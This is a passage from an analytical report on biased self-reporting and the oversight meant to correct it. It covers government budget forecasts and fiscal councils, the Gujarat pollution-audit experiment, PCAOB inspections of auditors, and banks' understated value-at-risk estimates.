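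A target can also make forecasts too pessimistic. Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s. From 1994 to 2004, when it was aiming for a balanced budget under stricter budget procedures, it overestimated them, perhaps because the government wanted a margin against missing its target. How a target affects bias seems to depend on whether a government expects to suffer more for forecasting that it will miss the target or for actually missing it.

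### Chile's expert panels

Chile's government revenue rises and falls with the price of copper. The government introduced a fiscal rule in 2000 and wrote it into law in 2006. Under the rule, it sets a target for its structural balance, the balance it would have if output and the copper price were at their long-run levels. It can run a larger deficit than the target only to the extent that output is below trend or the copper price is below its ten-year trend. When they are above trend, it must save the extra revenue.

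A finance ministry could evade this rule by declaring a high copper price normal. Chile therefore took the two key estimates away from officials. In the middle of each year, one panel of experts estimates how far output is from its trend, and another estimates the medium-term price of copper. Politicians still decide what to tax and where to spend.

When copper prices rose between 2003 and 2008, the government saved most of the extra revenue despite intense pressure to spend it, then spent freely in the 2009 recession. Its official one-year-ahead forecasts were too low on average, by 0.8 percentage points for growth and 1.4% of GDP for the budget balance. Frankel credited the panels with this record and recommended that other countries copy them.

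But these averages cover 1977 to 2009, and the panels operated only in the last decade of that period, so the figures can't show whether bias fell when the experts took over. An error of 1.4% of GDP is also a large bias, even if it is in the safer direction. Later evidence makes Chile look less exceptional. *Authorities' Fiscal Forecasts in Latin America*, by Hadzi-Vaskov, Ricci and colleagues, examined budget forecasts from six countries, including Chile, between 2000 and 2018 and found no general optimism in most of them. The panels probably helped Chile to save its copper money, but the evidence that they removed a bias is weak.

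### Councils introduced at different dates

A better test compares many countries that introduced councils at different times. *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) does this for 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019.

Suppose country A sets up a council in 2011 and country B in 2015. Between 2005–2010 and 2011–2014, the typical error in growth forecasts falls from 1.5 points to 0.8 in A and from 1.4 to 1.2 in B. Country B had no council in either period, so researchers use its improvement of 0.2 to estimate how much A would have improved without one. They attribute the other 0.5 to A's council. They repeat the comparison for each date of introduction and average the results. Using A as a comparison for B after 2015 could make B's council look less effective than it is, because A's forecasts may still be improving as its own council becomes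 established.

Metz and colleagues found that errors in forecasts of growth, revenue and spending fell after countries introduced councils. Growth forecasts improved within two years, and revenue and spending forecasts after four to five. They argue that this delay fits a reputational explanation, in which governments change their behaviour as scrutiny continues. The delay could also arise because a council can compare a growth forecast with many others from the start, but needs years to learn how a ministry plans its spending. The smaller errors could reflect less spread as well as less bias.

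The method assumes that without a council, errors in A and B would have changed by the same amount, and there is reason to doubt this. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) listed 39 councils, two thirds of which began after 2007. Many were in Europe, where EU laws and a treaty required governments to have independent bodies monitor their budget rules. This requirement helps researchers because it led governments that were not already keen on honest forecasts to set up councils too. But the same reforms also tightened the budget rules, which could have changed forecasts even without a council.

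The debt crisis also makes it hard to tell how much the councils improved forecasts. In Frankel and Schreger's data, which end in 2011, Greece, Ireland and Portugal had the most over-optimistic budget forecasts in Europe. They set up councils in 2010, 2011 and 2012. Errors that large would probably have shrunk after the crisis even without councils, and we can't estimate by how much from countries that escaped the worst of it. Metz and colleagues report that their results hold when they use other ways of identifying the effect and measuring accuracy. This makes a statistical accident less likely, but a crisis or a reform that coincided with the councils could still explain the results.

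In France, a simple before-and-after comparison could overstate the effect of the fiscal council. Since 2013 the High Council of Public Finance, a body of 11 experts attached to the national audit court, has published opinions on the government's forecasts, but it cannot block them. Metz (2025) reports in *Cibles et prévisions budgétaires* that the government's average overestimate of growth fell from 0.57 points before the council to 0.30 after it. However, Metz found a clear break in 2013 only in the errors for public spending. When Metz repeated the test with a false starting date of 2011, a break in spending errors appeared then too, so the improvement had probably begun before the council existed.

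A second study, *Independent fiscal institution and macro-fiscal Forecasts* (Metz, 2026), compared the French government's errors with those of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Commission for the same years. If France had become easier to forecast, all three forecasters' errors would have shrunk. The government's spending forecasts improved by about half a point relative to those of the IMF and the Commission, but the council had no detectable effect on forecasts of growth, revenue or the budget balance. The smaller growth bias therefore seems to be due more to years that were easier to forecast than to the council.

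### How outsiders can inherit a government's bias

This comparison works only if the outsiders form their own view. *Fiscal Forecast Errors* (Merola and Pérez, 2012) gives reason to doubt that they do. It compares forecasts by national governments, the Commission and the OECD of the budgets of 15 European countries from 1999 to 2007. In election years, the governments' forecasts were too favourable by 0.67% of GDP, after adjustment for errors in growth forecasts and other factors. The Commission's were too favourable by 0.37% and the OECD's by 0.40%, more than half the governments' bias, although neither body was standing for election.

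Merola and Pérez's explanation is private information. Unlike an outsider, a finance ministry knows the latest tax receipts and the measures it is about to announce. Suppose public data point to a deficit of 4% of GDP and the ministry publishes a forecast of 3%. The ministry may know some good news, or it may be understating the deficit. An outsider who can't tell which may forecast 3.5%. If there was no good news, the outsider's forecast contains half of the ministry's bias.

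They also work out how hard a reviewer with the power to impose penalties should press. In their model, a penalty makes the government publish a blend of two forecasts, with weight *w* on what public data support and 1 − *w* on its own better informed but politically biased figure. The weight that gives the smallest average squared error is

*w* = σ²(bias) / (σ²(bias) + σ²(information))

where σ²(bias) is the variance of the political bias and σ²(information) is the variance of the error that comes from lacking the private information. If the private information is typically worth 1% of GDP and the bias typically varies by 0.5%, *w* is only 0.2. The reviewer does best to let most of the bias through, because a stricter penalty would also throw away what the government knows. If the reviewer gets better data and the information gap shrinks to 0.5%, *w* rises to 0.5. Access to information is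 therefore worth more than the facts it reveals, since it also lets a reviewer be stricter. The formula covers only bias that varies unpredictably. A reviewer could simply subtract a constant bias, much as an uplift corrects a railway budget, until the government learned to exaggerate more.

The data fit this model but don't prove it. Governments may spend more than planned before an election, which even a forecaster who had copied nothing from them would not expect. The Commission and the OECD are also not fully independent. Member governments can see the two institutions' forecasts in advance and discuss them with the staff, who usually have to explain any departure from a government's own figures. Budgets for the year ahead turned out slightly better than these governments had forecast, by 0.13% of GDP, so the governments were not optimistic in general. The typical error was about 1.4%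 of GDP for governments and the OECD, and 1.3% for the Commission. Having the Commission or the OECD make the forecasts would have reduced the election-year bias but hardly the size of the errors.

If outsiders do inherit the government's bias, the French comparison probably understates what the council achieved. A council that made the government more honest would also have improved the Commission's forecasts for France, so the gap between the government's forecasts and the Commission's would reflect only part of the change.

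### Making the forecast or only endorsing it

A national council can get better access to the ministry's information than an international body can, and Beetsma and colleagues found that newer councils are more likely than old ones to have a legal right to it. Councils differ more in how they use the information than in their access to it. In Belgium and the Netherlands, long-established public bodies produce forecasts that the government must use in its budget. Most newer councils instead assess the ministry's forecast, and some governments must either follow the council's view or explain why they disagree. Beetsma and colleagues described experience with this requirement as mixed.

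A council that only endorses a ministry's forecasts can be expected to remove less bias than one that makes its own. If growth anywhere between 1% and 2% is plausible, the ministry can publish 1.9% every year without giving the council grounds to object to any single forecast. A council that makes its own forecast has to pick a figure, and if it has nothing to gain from a high one, it will tend to pick one near the middle of the range.

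The evidence points the same way, though it is not strong. Among euro countries with deficits above the 3% cap, Frankel and Schreger found that budget forecasts were less optimistic where an independent national body produced them. Dutch forecasts of growth and revenue were realistic by European standards, according to research that Frankel cites, although the Netherlands is under the same cap as its neighbours. A Dutch policy of basing budgets on trend growth explains part of this, according to the same research. The Dutch forecasting bureau has also existed since 1945, and a country that has let outsiders set its forecasts for so long may differ from France in other ways. A country that switched from having outsiders endorse its forecasts to having them produce the forecasts would be a cleaner comparison. France may make that switch, since the head of its audit court suggested in May 2025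 that the High Council could take over the government's forecasts.

Even a council that makes the forecast has to work from the policies the government gives it. American politicians have passed tax cuts with expiry dates while saying openly that they meant to extend them. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes independent forecasts for Congress, had to publish a baseline forecast in which the cuts expired on schedule and reduced revenue only slightly.

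## Pollution audits in Gujarat and inspections of company auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The experiment tested accountability more cleanly than Norway's scheme or the fiscal councils did, because it kept the measuring method the same and randomly selected which factories would stop choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. Pollution readings are measurements rather than forecasts, but as with railway budgets, the people paying for them would like the figures to be low.

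### Audits cheaper than the measurements

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired an audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year, sampled the waste water and chimney gas, and reported the readings to the factory and to the state's pollution control board. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report.

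Hardly anyone trusted the results. The board considered the readings too inaccurate to act on, so it reviewed most reports only as a formality. Factory owners then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits scrapped on the grounds that the board did not follow them up. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the samples.

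### New rules for half the factories

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The ordinary system continued for 240 of them. For the other 233, the economists chose the auditor at random, so a factory could no longer pick a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the readings showed. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would happen. The colleges were not allowed to audit this class of factory, so they had no need to please these factories as customers.

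In the second year the economists added a reward for accuracy. For each pollutant they subtracted the back-check from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-checks, then averaged the results into one score. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000. Readings that were too high could cancel out readings that were too low, so the formula penalised bias more than spread, and a careless but honest auditor could still score well.

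Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of ordinary factories. These checks did not affect anyone's pay, and they let the economists compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

### False readings under each system

The pattern is clearest for particles from boiler chimneys. At ordinary factories, auditors reported only 7% of particle readings above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look odd. The back-checks did not show the same cluster, as they would have if factories had been keeping their emissions just below the limit.

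| Share of readings | Ordinary factories: auditors | Ordinary factories: back-checks | New system: auditors | New system: back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Chimney particles: at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings at ordinary factories falsely showed compliance. Since the back-checks found 44% of readings over the limit, auditors were hiding about two violations in three. Under the new system, that share of false readings fell by roughly 80%, to about 5%. The average reading at ordinary factories was 0.30 standard deviations too low, and the new system removed about 70% of that bias. Some false reporting continued, as the remaining cluster of particle readings shows.

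Around 30% of factories in each group filed no report in a given year, and the factories that polluted most may have been the least likely to file. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the sample to account for this, the estimated fall in false compliance shrank from 23 percentage points to 19, which is still large.

### The same auditors under both systems

In Gujarat, nine of 42 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once in the first year, and 15 of 34 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare each of these firms' work under the two sets of rules. Comparing different firms could be misleading, because people who work under strict rules may be more skilled or honest to begin with.

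The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it audited a factory under the new system, and its readings there were 0.13 standard deviations higher. For organic matter in waste water that got no further treatment, 0.13 standard deviations is about 27 milligrams per litre, compared with a limit of 30.

This comparison rules out the most obvious innocent explanations. A firm that lacked the skill or equipment to measure pollution would have lacked it at every factory. Optimism about factories in general would also have affected both groups. Higher income can't explain the difference either, because a firm that earned more from the new system could have spent the money on better work for all its clients. The firms knew how to measure pollution accurately, and they reported it accurately more often when the factory had not chosen them and was not paying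 them.

The same-firm comparison has two weaknesses. The difference is clear in the more than 13,000 reported readings but less clear in the roughly 1,100 that have a matching back-check. In that smaller group it was 0.15 standard deviations, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the new rules had no effect. An audit firm could also have sent its better teams to the factories where it expected checks.

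The official measuring method was the same under both systems, but auditors didn't always use it. The new fee covered the cost of sampling, while the ordinary price often didn't. The experiment therefore shows that auditors may not use a good method when nobody pays for it or checks the results, but not that accountability can make up for a bad method.

### Which changes mattered

The sample was too small to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that each would work alone. If factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would win business despite occasional back-checks. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or share it with the factory. And an auditor chosen at random but paid too little to take samples would still have to invent readings.

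Auditors reported more pollution at factories under the new system from the first season, a year before the accuracy bonus began. Random assignment, the flat fee and back-checks therefore seem to have had an effect without the bonus. But the reported readings fell through the first year and then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. Duflo and colleagues attribute the jump to the bonus and the downward trend to cleaner factories. Some of the first-year decline may also have come from auditors who went back to reporting low readings once they saw that bad back-checks carried no penalty.

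Audit firms that had recently been back-checked at an ordinary factory reported more accurately at other ordinary factories, even though the back-checks carried no penalty. Presumably they now thought their work might be checked there too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

All the back-checks at ordinary factories took place in the last months of the second year, when the bonus was in force. The 80% fall in false compliance is therefore the effect of the whole package, and nobody knows how large the fall would have been without the bonus.

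### Less pollution, mostly from the worst factories

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. Water pollution was 0.30 lower, while the difference in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. Extremely high readings at a few factories outside the new system account for part of the overall difference, which shrinks to 0.11 when the top 1% of readings are capped.

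The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories. Accurate reports gave these factories the most reason to cut pollution, because the board was much more likely to penalize them. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit.

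Duflo and colleagues also tested whether more government inspections would help. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), their report for the research funder 3ie, describes how retired officials increased inspections at randomly chosen factories from about two to four a year. The board cited these factories for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. These preliminary results suggest that extra checking achieves little when a bad result is still several steps away from a penalty.

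The experiment lasted two years and covered two industrial regions of one state. Over a longer period, auditors might have learned to collude with the colleges that checked them. The biggest obstacle to applying the results elsewhere is that the colleges could measure the pollution themselves. A second team can sample the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can check the estimated chance of a rare accident by measuring it again. When outcomes take a long time to appear, a reviewer can check only the reasoning and data behind an estimate.

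### Gujarat after the experiment

The board's leaders approved a reform in 2012 but did not put it into effect until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019). The new scheme included random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' research network, J-PAL, reports that software has matched auditors to factories since March 2015, so officials have no say in the choice. The economists did not recommend the accuracy bonus to the board, and it does not appear to be part of the permanent scheme. Gujarat therefore adopted a weaker package than the one that produced the 80% fall.

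Later evidence on the scheme is discouraging, though it does not settle whether false reporting returned. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined audit reports on 26 large plants from 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, found that only six of the reports included a calculation of the plant's total emissions, and five of those calculations were wrong. Auditors' chimney readings did not match those from the board's inspections and from automatic monitors. The public could not see the reports. CAG concluded that these failings defeated the scheme's purpose.

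Readings taken on different days can differ even when nobody has falsified them, and CAG did not repeat the back-checks that had exposed false reporting in the experiment. CAG also found that the board had too few staff. The number of factories with permits more than tripled between 2008 and 2020, while the number of samples the board took rose by only a quarter. If factories expect that the board won't act on a bad report, even an accurate audit will do little to reduce pollution.

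India has since adopted random assignment nationally, at least on paper. Rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require it for environmental audits, although under another clause an auditor's duties include audits assigned by a project's owner. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. In March 2026 the ministry chose the National Productivity Council, a government body, to run the system. The council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* still lists the application forms for auditors as coming soon.

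### Company auditors and countries that blocked inspectors

Companies whose shares trade in the United States choose and pay their own auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did and as bond issuers do with credit rating agencies. American audit firms used to review one another's work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced this peer review with inspections by a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) (*Credible Financial Statements Help Firms Raise Financing and Increase Investment*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015). The PCAOB also decides which audit firms may audit these companies, and it can fine audit firms.

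Congress let companies keep choosing their own auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, had argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed. The American system therefore has something like Gujarat's back-checks, but without random assignment or pooled payment. Duflo and colleagues expected back-checks to be weak without those two measures, because an auditor who wants to be rehired still gains from being lenient.

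This is hard to test with American companies alone, because their auditors all came under the new regulator. Foreign companies offer a comparison. The law requires the PCAOB to inspect any firm that audits an SEC-registered company, wherever the firm is based, but some governments would not let its inspectors in. At one point the PCAOB listed more than 400 companies whose auditors it could not inspect, and The Accountant, a trade magazine, named the European Commission, China and Switzerland as the authorities refusing access. Researchers could therefore compare companies that all raised money in the United States but differed in whether the PCAOB could inspect their auditors.

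*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* made this comparison and found better audits where inspectors had access. The auditors did not choose whether they could be inspected, so the comparison is fairer than one between firms that volunteer for checks and firms that don't. But governments did not refuse access at random, and a country that keeps foreign inspectors out may also have weaker courts or more secretive companies, either of which could make its audits worse.

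*Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. American rules did not apply to these companies, so a change in those rules could not have improved their accounts directly. Their audits still improved after the auditor's first inspection, beyond what the threat of inspection had already achieved. Inspection seems to have changed how these auditors worked in general, including for clients outside the PCAOB's authority.

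The evidence is less clear on whether the threat of inspection matters more than the inspection itself. *Audit Regulation and Debt Financing*, which examined how companies outside the United States borrow, found that the threat had a larger effect. The two studies measure different things, and lenders may respond to the prospect of inspection before auditors have changed much.

Investors behave as if inspections matter. Shroff found that after an auditor received a report with no deficiencies, its non-American clients raised additional outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. The effects were larger in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors. Chen and Conaway, in *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?*, found that the share prices of American multinationals reacted negatively when a country where they had large operations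 refused to let inspectors in, and positively when it later allowed them in. These reactions show that investors trust inspected accounts more, but not that the accounts are less biased.

*Audit regulation and cost of equity capital* (2020) reports that access for inspectors was associated with better forecasts by financial analysts, which is a reason to think that the information itself improved. The evidence on government budgets suggested that outside forecasters can inherit bias from the figures they are given, and the analysts here seem to have benefited from more reliable figures.

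However, the PCAOB studies are less conclusive than the Gujarat experiment. Researchers can't check a company's true profit the way engineering colleges checked pollution readings in Gujarat, because profit depends on estimates such as how many customers will fail to pay. They instead judge audits by indirect signs, such as how readily auditors warn that a client may go out of business. They can tell that audits improved under inspection, but not what share of the bias disappeared. Permission to inspect may also achieve little without enforcement. Audit quality at Chinese companies listed in the United States did not detectably change as the likelihood of inspection rose and later fell.

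### The PCAOB in 2026

The PCAOB's 2026 reports on the six largest audit firms showed improvement (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). A staff report in October found that audits had kept improving in 2025 across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*).

The regulator's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, announced plans in June to revamp the inspections and a new standard for how firms control the quality of their audits (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In August the regulator planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has also strengthened its powers of investigation, and by mid-November it had created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to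 further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

Whether audits have really improved is in dispute. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimated a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance produced the sharp drop in deficiencies at the four largest firms. The firms may have become better at auditing, or the inspectors may have changed their methods or become more lenient. According to the article, the PCAOB had not identified any change in the firms' work that would explain so large an improvement. The overhaul announced in June 2026 came too late to affect inspections carried out in 2025, but attitudes may have shifted earlier.

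A similar puzzle was less likely to arise from the colleges' back-checks in Gujarat, because a back-check measures the amount of pollution in a sample, which doesn't depend on how strict the tester is. A count of deficiencies depends on both the auditor's work and what the inspector counts as a deficiency. To separate the two, a second team could re-inspect a random selection of the same audits, using the standards of a few years ago and without knowing the first team's findings.

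## Banks' own estimates of their trading losses

A bank's estimate of what it could lose on its trades is easier to check than a company's true profit, because each day's result shows whether the loss exceeded the estimate. Large banks make these estimates themselves, and regulators use them to set how much capital a bank must hold. Capital is money from the bank's owners, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. It costs a bank more than borrowed money does, so banks gain from low estimates, even though since the late 1990s regulators have penalised banks whose losses exceed their estimates too often.

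### How value-at-risk works

Value-at-risk is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, usually 1%. Suppose a bank's daily trading result averages zero and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10 million. Its loss will exceed 2.33 standard deviations on 1% of days, so its value-at-risk is $23.3 million. It should lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year, and each such day is called an exception.

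Banks estimate their potential trading losses from past prices. In one common method, the bank applies each day's price changes from the last one to three years to its current holdings and finds the loss that would have been exceeded on only 1% of those days. The bank chooses the method and the length of the history. If markets have just become volatile, a long history made up mostly of calm days gives a lower estimate than a short, recent one.

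To set the capital requirement, regulators convert the daily figure to a ten-day one, typically by multiplying it by the square root of ten, and then multiply the result by at least three. The bank in the example needs $221 million in capital. If its staff estimated the standard deviation at $8 million instead of $10 million, daily value-at-risk would fall to $18.6 million and the capital requirement to $177 million, a reduction of $44 million for the same holdings.

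### Penalties for too many exceptions

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulators, tried to discourage such savings with backtesting, which compares past risk estimates with the losses that followed. Under the Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996), supervisors count a bank's exceptions over the past year and raise the multiplier if there are too many.

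| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance of this result if the model covers 99% of days | Chance if it covers only 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 3.40 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

If trading results follow a bell curve, a model that covers 97% of days instead of 99% gives estimates that are about 20% too low, like the $8 million version in the example. A year's count of exceptions can't reliably tell the two models apart. About one in nine accurate models ends the year in the yellow or red zone, and about one in eight of the 97% models stays in the green.

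The Basel Committee therefore left room for judgment. In the yellow zone the multiplier normally rises, but a bank can avoid the increase by showing that its model is sound. In the red zone the increase is meant to be automatic, and in severe cases the supervisor can stop the bank from using its model.

The increases are modest because the Committee chose them mainly to bring capital back to what an accurate model would have required. If a bank has five exceptions in 250 days, its estimates covered its losses on 98% of days. If its trading results follow a bell curve, the estimates would have to be about 14% higher to cover 99%. Raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.40 increases required capital by nearly that much, so the penalty includes little punishment beyond the missing capital.

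### Exceptions from 2002 to 2013

In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) collected the value-at-risk figures and exceptions of 16 large American, Canadian and European commercial banks. Their main sample has 497 observations, each covering one bank in one quarter. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days, and the banks averaged 0.54.

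That average is misleading because the exceptions were concentrated in the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The banks had 0.09 exceptions per quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. Their loss estimates were too high in calm years and much too low in the crisis, when regulators most needed them. UBS, a Swiss bank, had 25 exceptions in a single quarter.

The caution in calm years may be a response to the penalty, since a bank that wants to avoid a fifth exception has reason to report a little extra risk. Fee income may also have contributed. The Basel Committee warned that including it in the daily trading result can hide losses that a bank's model failed to predict.

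Sudden market movements would have caused many exceptions in the crisis even if every bank had been honest, so Begley and colleagues looked at which banks had the most. They compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter, which removes the effects of lasting differences in skill and of shocks that hit every bank. When a bank's equity (its owners' stake as a share of its assets) was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter. By their rough calculation, this corresponds to understating risk by about 20%.

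A drop of one standard deviation would take equity from 6% of assets to about 3.7%. Most quarterly changes within a bank would have been smaller, so they would have had a smaller effect.

Capital requirements based on value-at-risk were also large in 2008, averaging $1.67 billion per bank, about half of what the banks paid out in dividends that year.

### Incentives or poor models

When a bank that is short of capital takes bigger risks, its value-at-risk should rise with the risk, so losses should still exceed it on 1% of days. More exceptions mean that the estimate was too low for the risk the bank took. But the banks that lost capital in the crisis may simply have been the ones with the worst models, which would also give them more exceptions.

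Begley and colleagues tested this explanation using the boundary between the green and yellow zones. The fifth exception in a year raises the multiplier by 0.40 and brings extra scrutiny, while the sixth adds only 0.10. A bank that expects to stay in the green zone therefore has a much stronger reason to be careful than one that expects to be in the yellow zone anyway, even though the second bank's model is probably not much worse.

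Begley and colleagues counted each bank's exceptions over three quarters, then compared how many more it had in the fourth. Banks with two or three exceptions, which could expect to finish the year in the green zone, averaged 0.50 more in the fourth quarter. Banks with four to seven, which could expect to finish in the yellow zone, averaged 2.48 more, almost five times as many. When the researchers moved the boundary between the zones to artificial positions, they found no meaningful effect.

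The fivefold difference is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 24 observations were in the yellow group, and most of them probably came from the crisis, because exceptions were so rare in other years. Volatile markets also tend to stay volatile for months, so a bank with many recent exceptions is likely to have more exceptions whatever its incentives. Having so few observations also makes it hard to distinguish a sudden jump at the boundary from a steep but steady rise.

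Other results also point to incentives. The link between low equity and exceptions was stronger at banks with large trading businesses, which had more to save, and after a fall in a bank's share price, when raising new capital is harder. The link persisted when Begley and colleagues excluded 2007, when outdated models would have underestimated losses most, and when they adjusted for each bank's earlier exceptions. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, a one-standard-deviation fall in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

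There is also some evidence of how banks lowered their figures. Value-at-risk should rise after markets become more volatile, but it rose less at banks with low equity, though this result is weaker than the others (p = 0.08).

The main weakness is that the effect comes from the crisis period. Outside it, the link between equity and exceptions was indistinguishable from zero once Begley and colleagues compared banks with their own averages and with one another. Poor modelling alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the modelling would have had to get worse at the banks and times where low estimates were most valuable. But the evidence shows underreporting under severe pressure rather than as a routine practice. Quick feedback was also not enough to prevent bias, since these banks learned every day whether their losses had exceeded their estimates.

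### When underreporting pays

A bank that underreports its risk saves capital now and may need extra capital later. Let *S* be the capital it saves, *p* the probability that supervisors detect the underreporting and impose a penalty, and *F* the extra capital they then require. If a dollar of capital costs the same in both periods, underreporting pays when

*S* > *p* × *F*

Sizova (2021), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, derives a more general version, in which a bank reports its risk truthfully only if the expected penalty for understating it is at least as large as what the bank would save by doing so.

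The bank in the earlier example saves $44 million by underreporting its risk by 20% for a year. According to the Basel table, it has an 87% chance of five or more exceptions, which would raise its multiplier by 0.73 on average. If the bank then reports honestly for the year in which it pays the penalty, its ten-day value-at-risk is $73.7 million, and the penalty is about $54 million of extra capital. The expected penalty is therefore 0.87 × 54, or about $47 million. An honest bank can also be penalized by chance, and its expected penalty is about $4 million. Underreporting thus saves $44 million and adds $43 million in expected penalties, so the bank roughly breaks even.

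If the bank continues to underreport, the higher multiplier applies to the understated figure, and the bank needs about $214 million in capital on average, compared with $225 million for an honest bank. Even at the maximum multiplier of 4, a bank that reports less than three quarters of its true risk needs less capital than an honest bank in the green zone. Extra scrutiny and the threat of losing permission to use its model may still deter it.

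In a crisis, the cost of capital changes the calculation. Suppose capital costs a bank 30 cents per dollar a year during the crisis and 10 cents afterwards. The saving of $44 million is then worth about $13 million, while $43 million of extra capital a year later costs about $4 million. Underreporting pays three times over. The general condition is

*c*₁ × *S* > *p* × *c*₂ × *F*

where *c*₁ is the cost of a dollar of capital now and *c*₂ is its cost when the penalty falls due. Deterrence weakens whenever *c*₁ rises above *c*₂.

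The expected penalty also shrinks in a crisis. Even honest banks then have many exceptions, and a bank that expects at least ten even if it reports honestly gets no higher multiplier for having more. A bank that fails avoids the penalty entirely. Supervisors may also excuse some exceptions, because the Basel Committee accepted that nearly all models may fail to predict a burst of volatility.

Begley and colleagues suggest that regulators adjust the penalty according to how short of capital the bank and the whole sector are. They also suggest comparing each bank's exceptions with the average for other banks in the same quarter, which would make it harder for a bank to blame the market for exceptions caused by its own low estimates.

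### Softer models and outside examinations

The rules permit several methods of estimating risk, so a bank can report less risk without falsifying anything. Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026), in *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, found that banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative methods. Banks that used a less conservative simulation method reported lower market risk to the regulator but had more of it. Each choice may be defensible, but together they bias the estimates in the bank's favour. This resembles the grey area that Flyvbjerg described between sincere optimism and deliberate misrepresentation.

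A 2013 American reform intended to capture trading risk more fully did not solve the problem, and banks still did the measuring themselves. Sizova studied 19 banks from 2002 to 2016 and found that American banks reported less risk and had more exceptions after the reform. Banks with many exceptions were slightly more likely to report switching to a model that required more capital, but the new models performed worse afterwards.

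Supervisors can also examine a bank's figures directly. *Loss underreporting and the auditing role of bank exams* compares the losses banks first reported with their later revisions. Banks were more likely to understate losses when they were performing poorly. Like the back-checks in Gujarat, examinations brought out understated problems, leading banks to restate their results to show greater difficulties. This happened even at highly rated banks, where problems were only beginning to appear. The losses were accounting losses rather than value-at-risk estimates, so the study does not show that examiners could correct a trading model.

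### Limits on banks' own models

Regulators have responded to the failures of the crisis by limiting how much a bank's own model can reduce its required capital. One limit is a floor based on a standard formula that the bank does not control. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to set this floor at 72.5% of the amount the formula gives, applied to all of a bank's risks together.

Suppose a floor of 72.5% applied to trading alone, and the standard formula gave $300 million for the bank in the example. The bank would need at least $218 million whatever its model produced. Understating its risk by 20% would then save it about $3 million instead of $44 million, even if nobody detected the low estimate. But a bank whose true risk justified only $150 million would also need $218 million, so it would have less reason to reduce its risk or measure it well.

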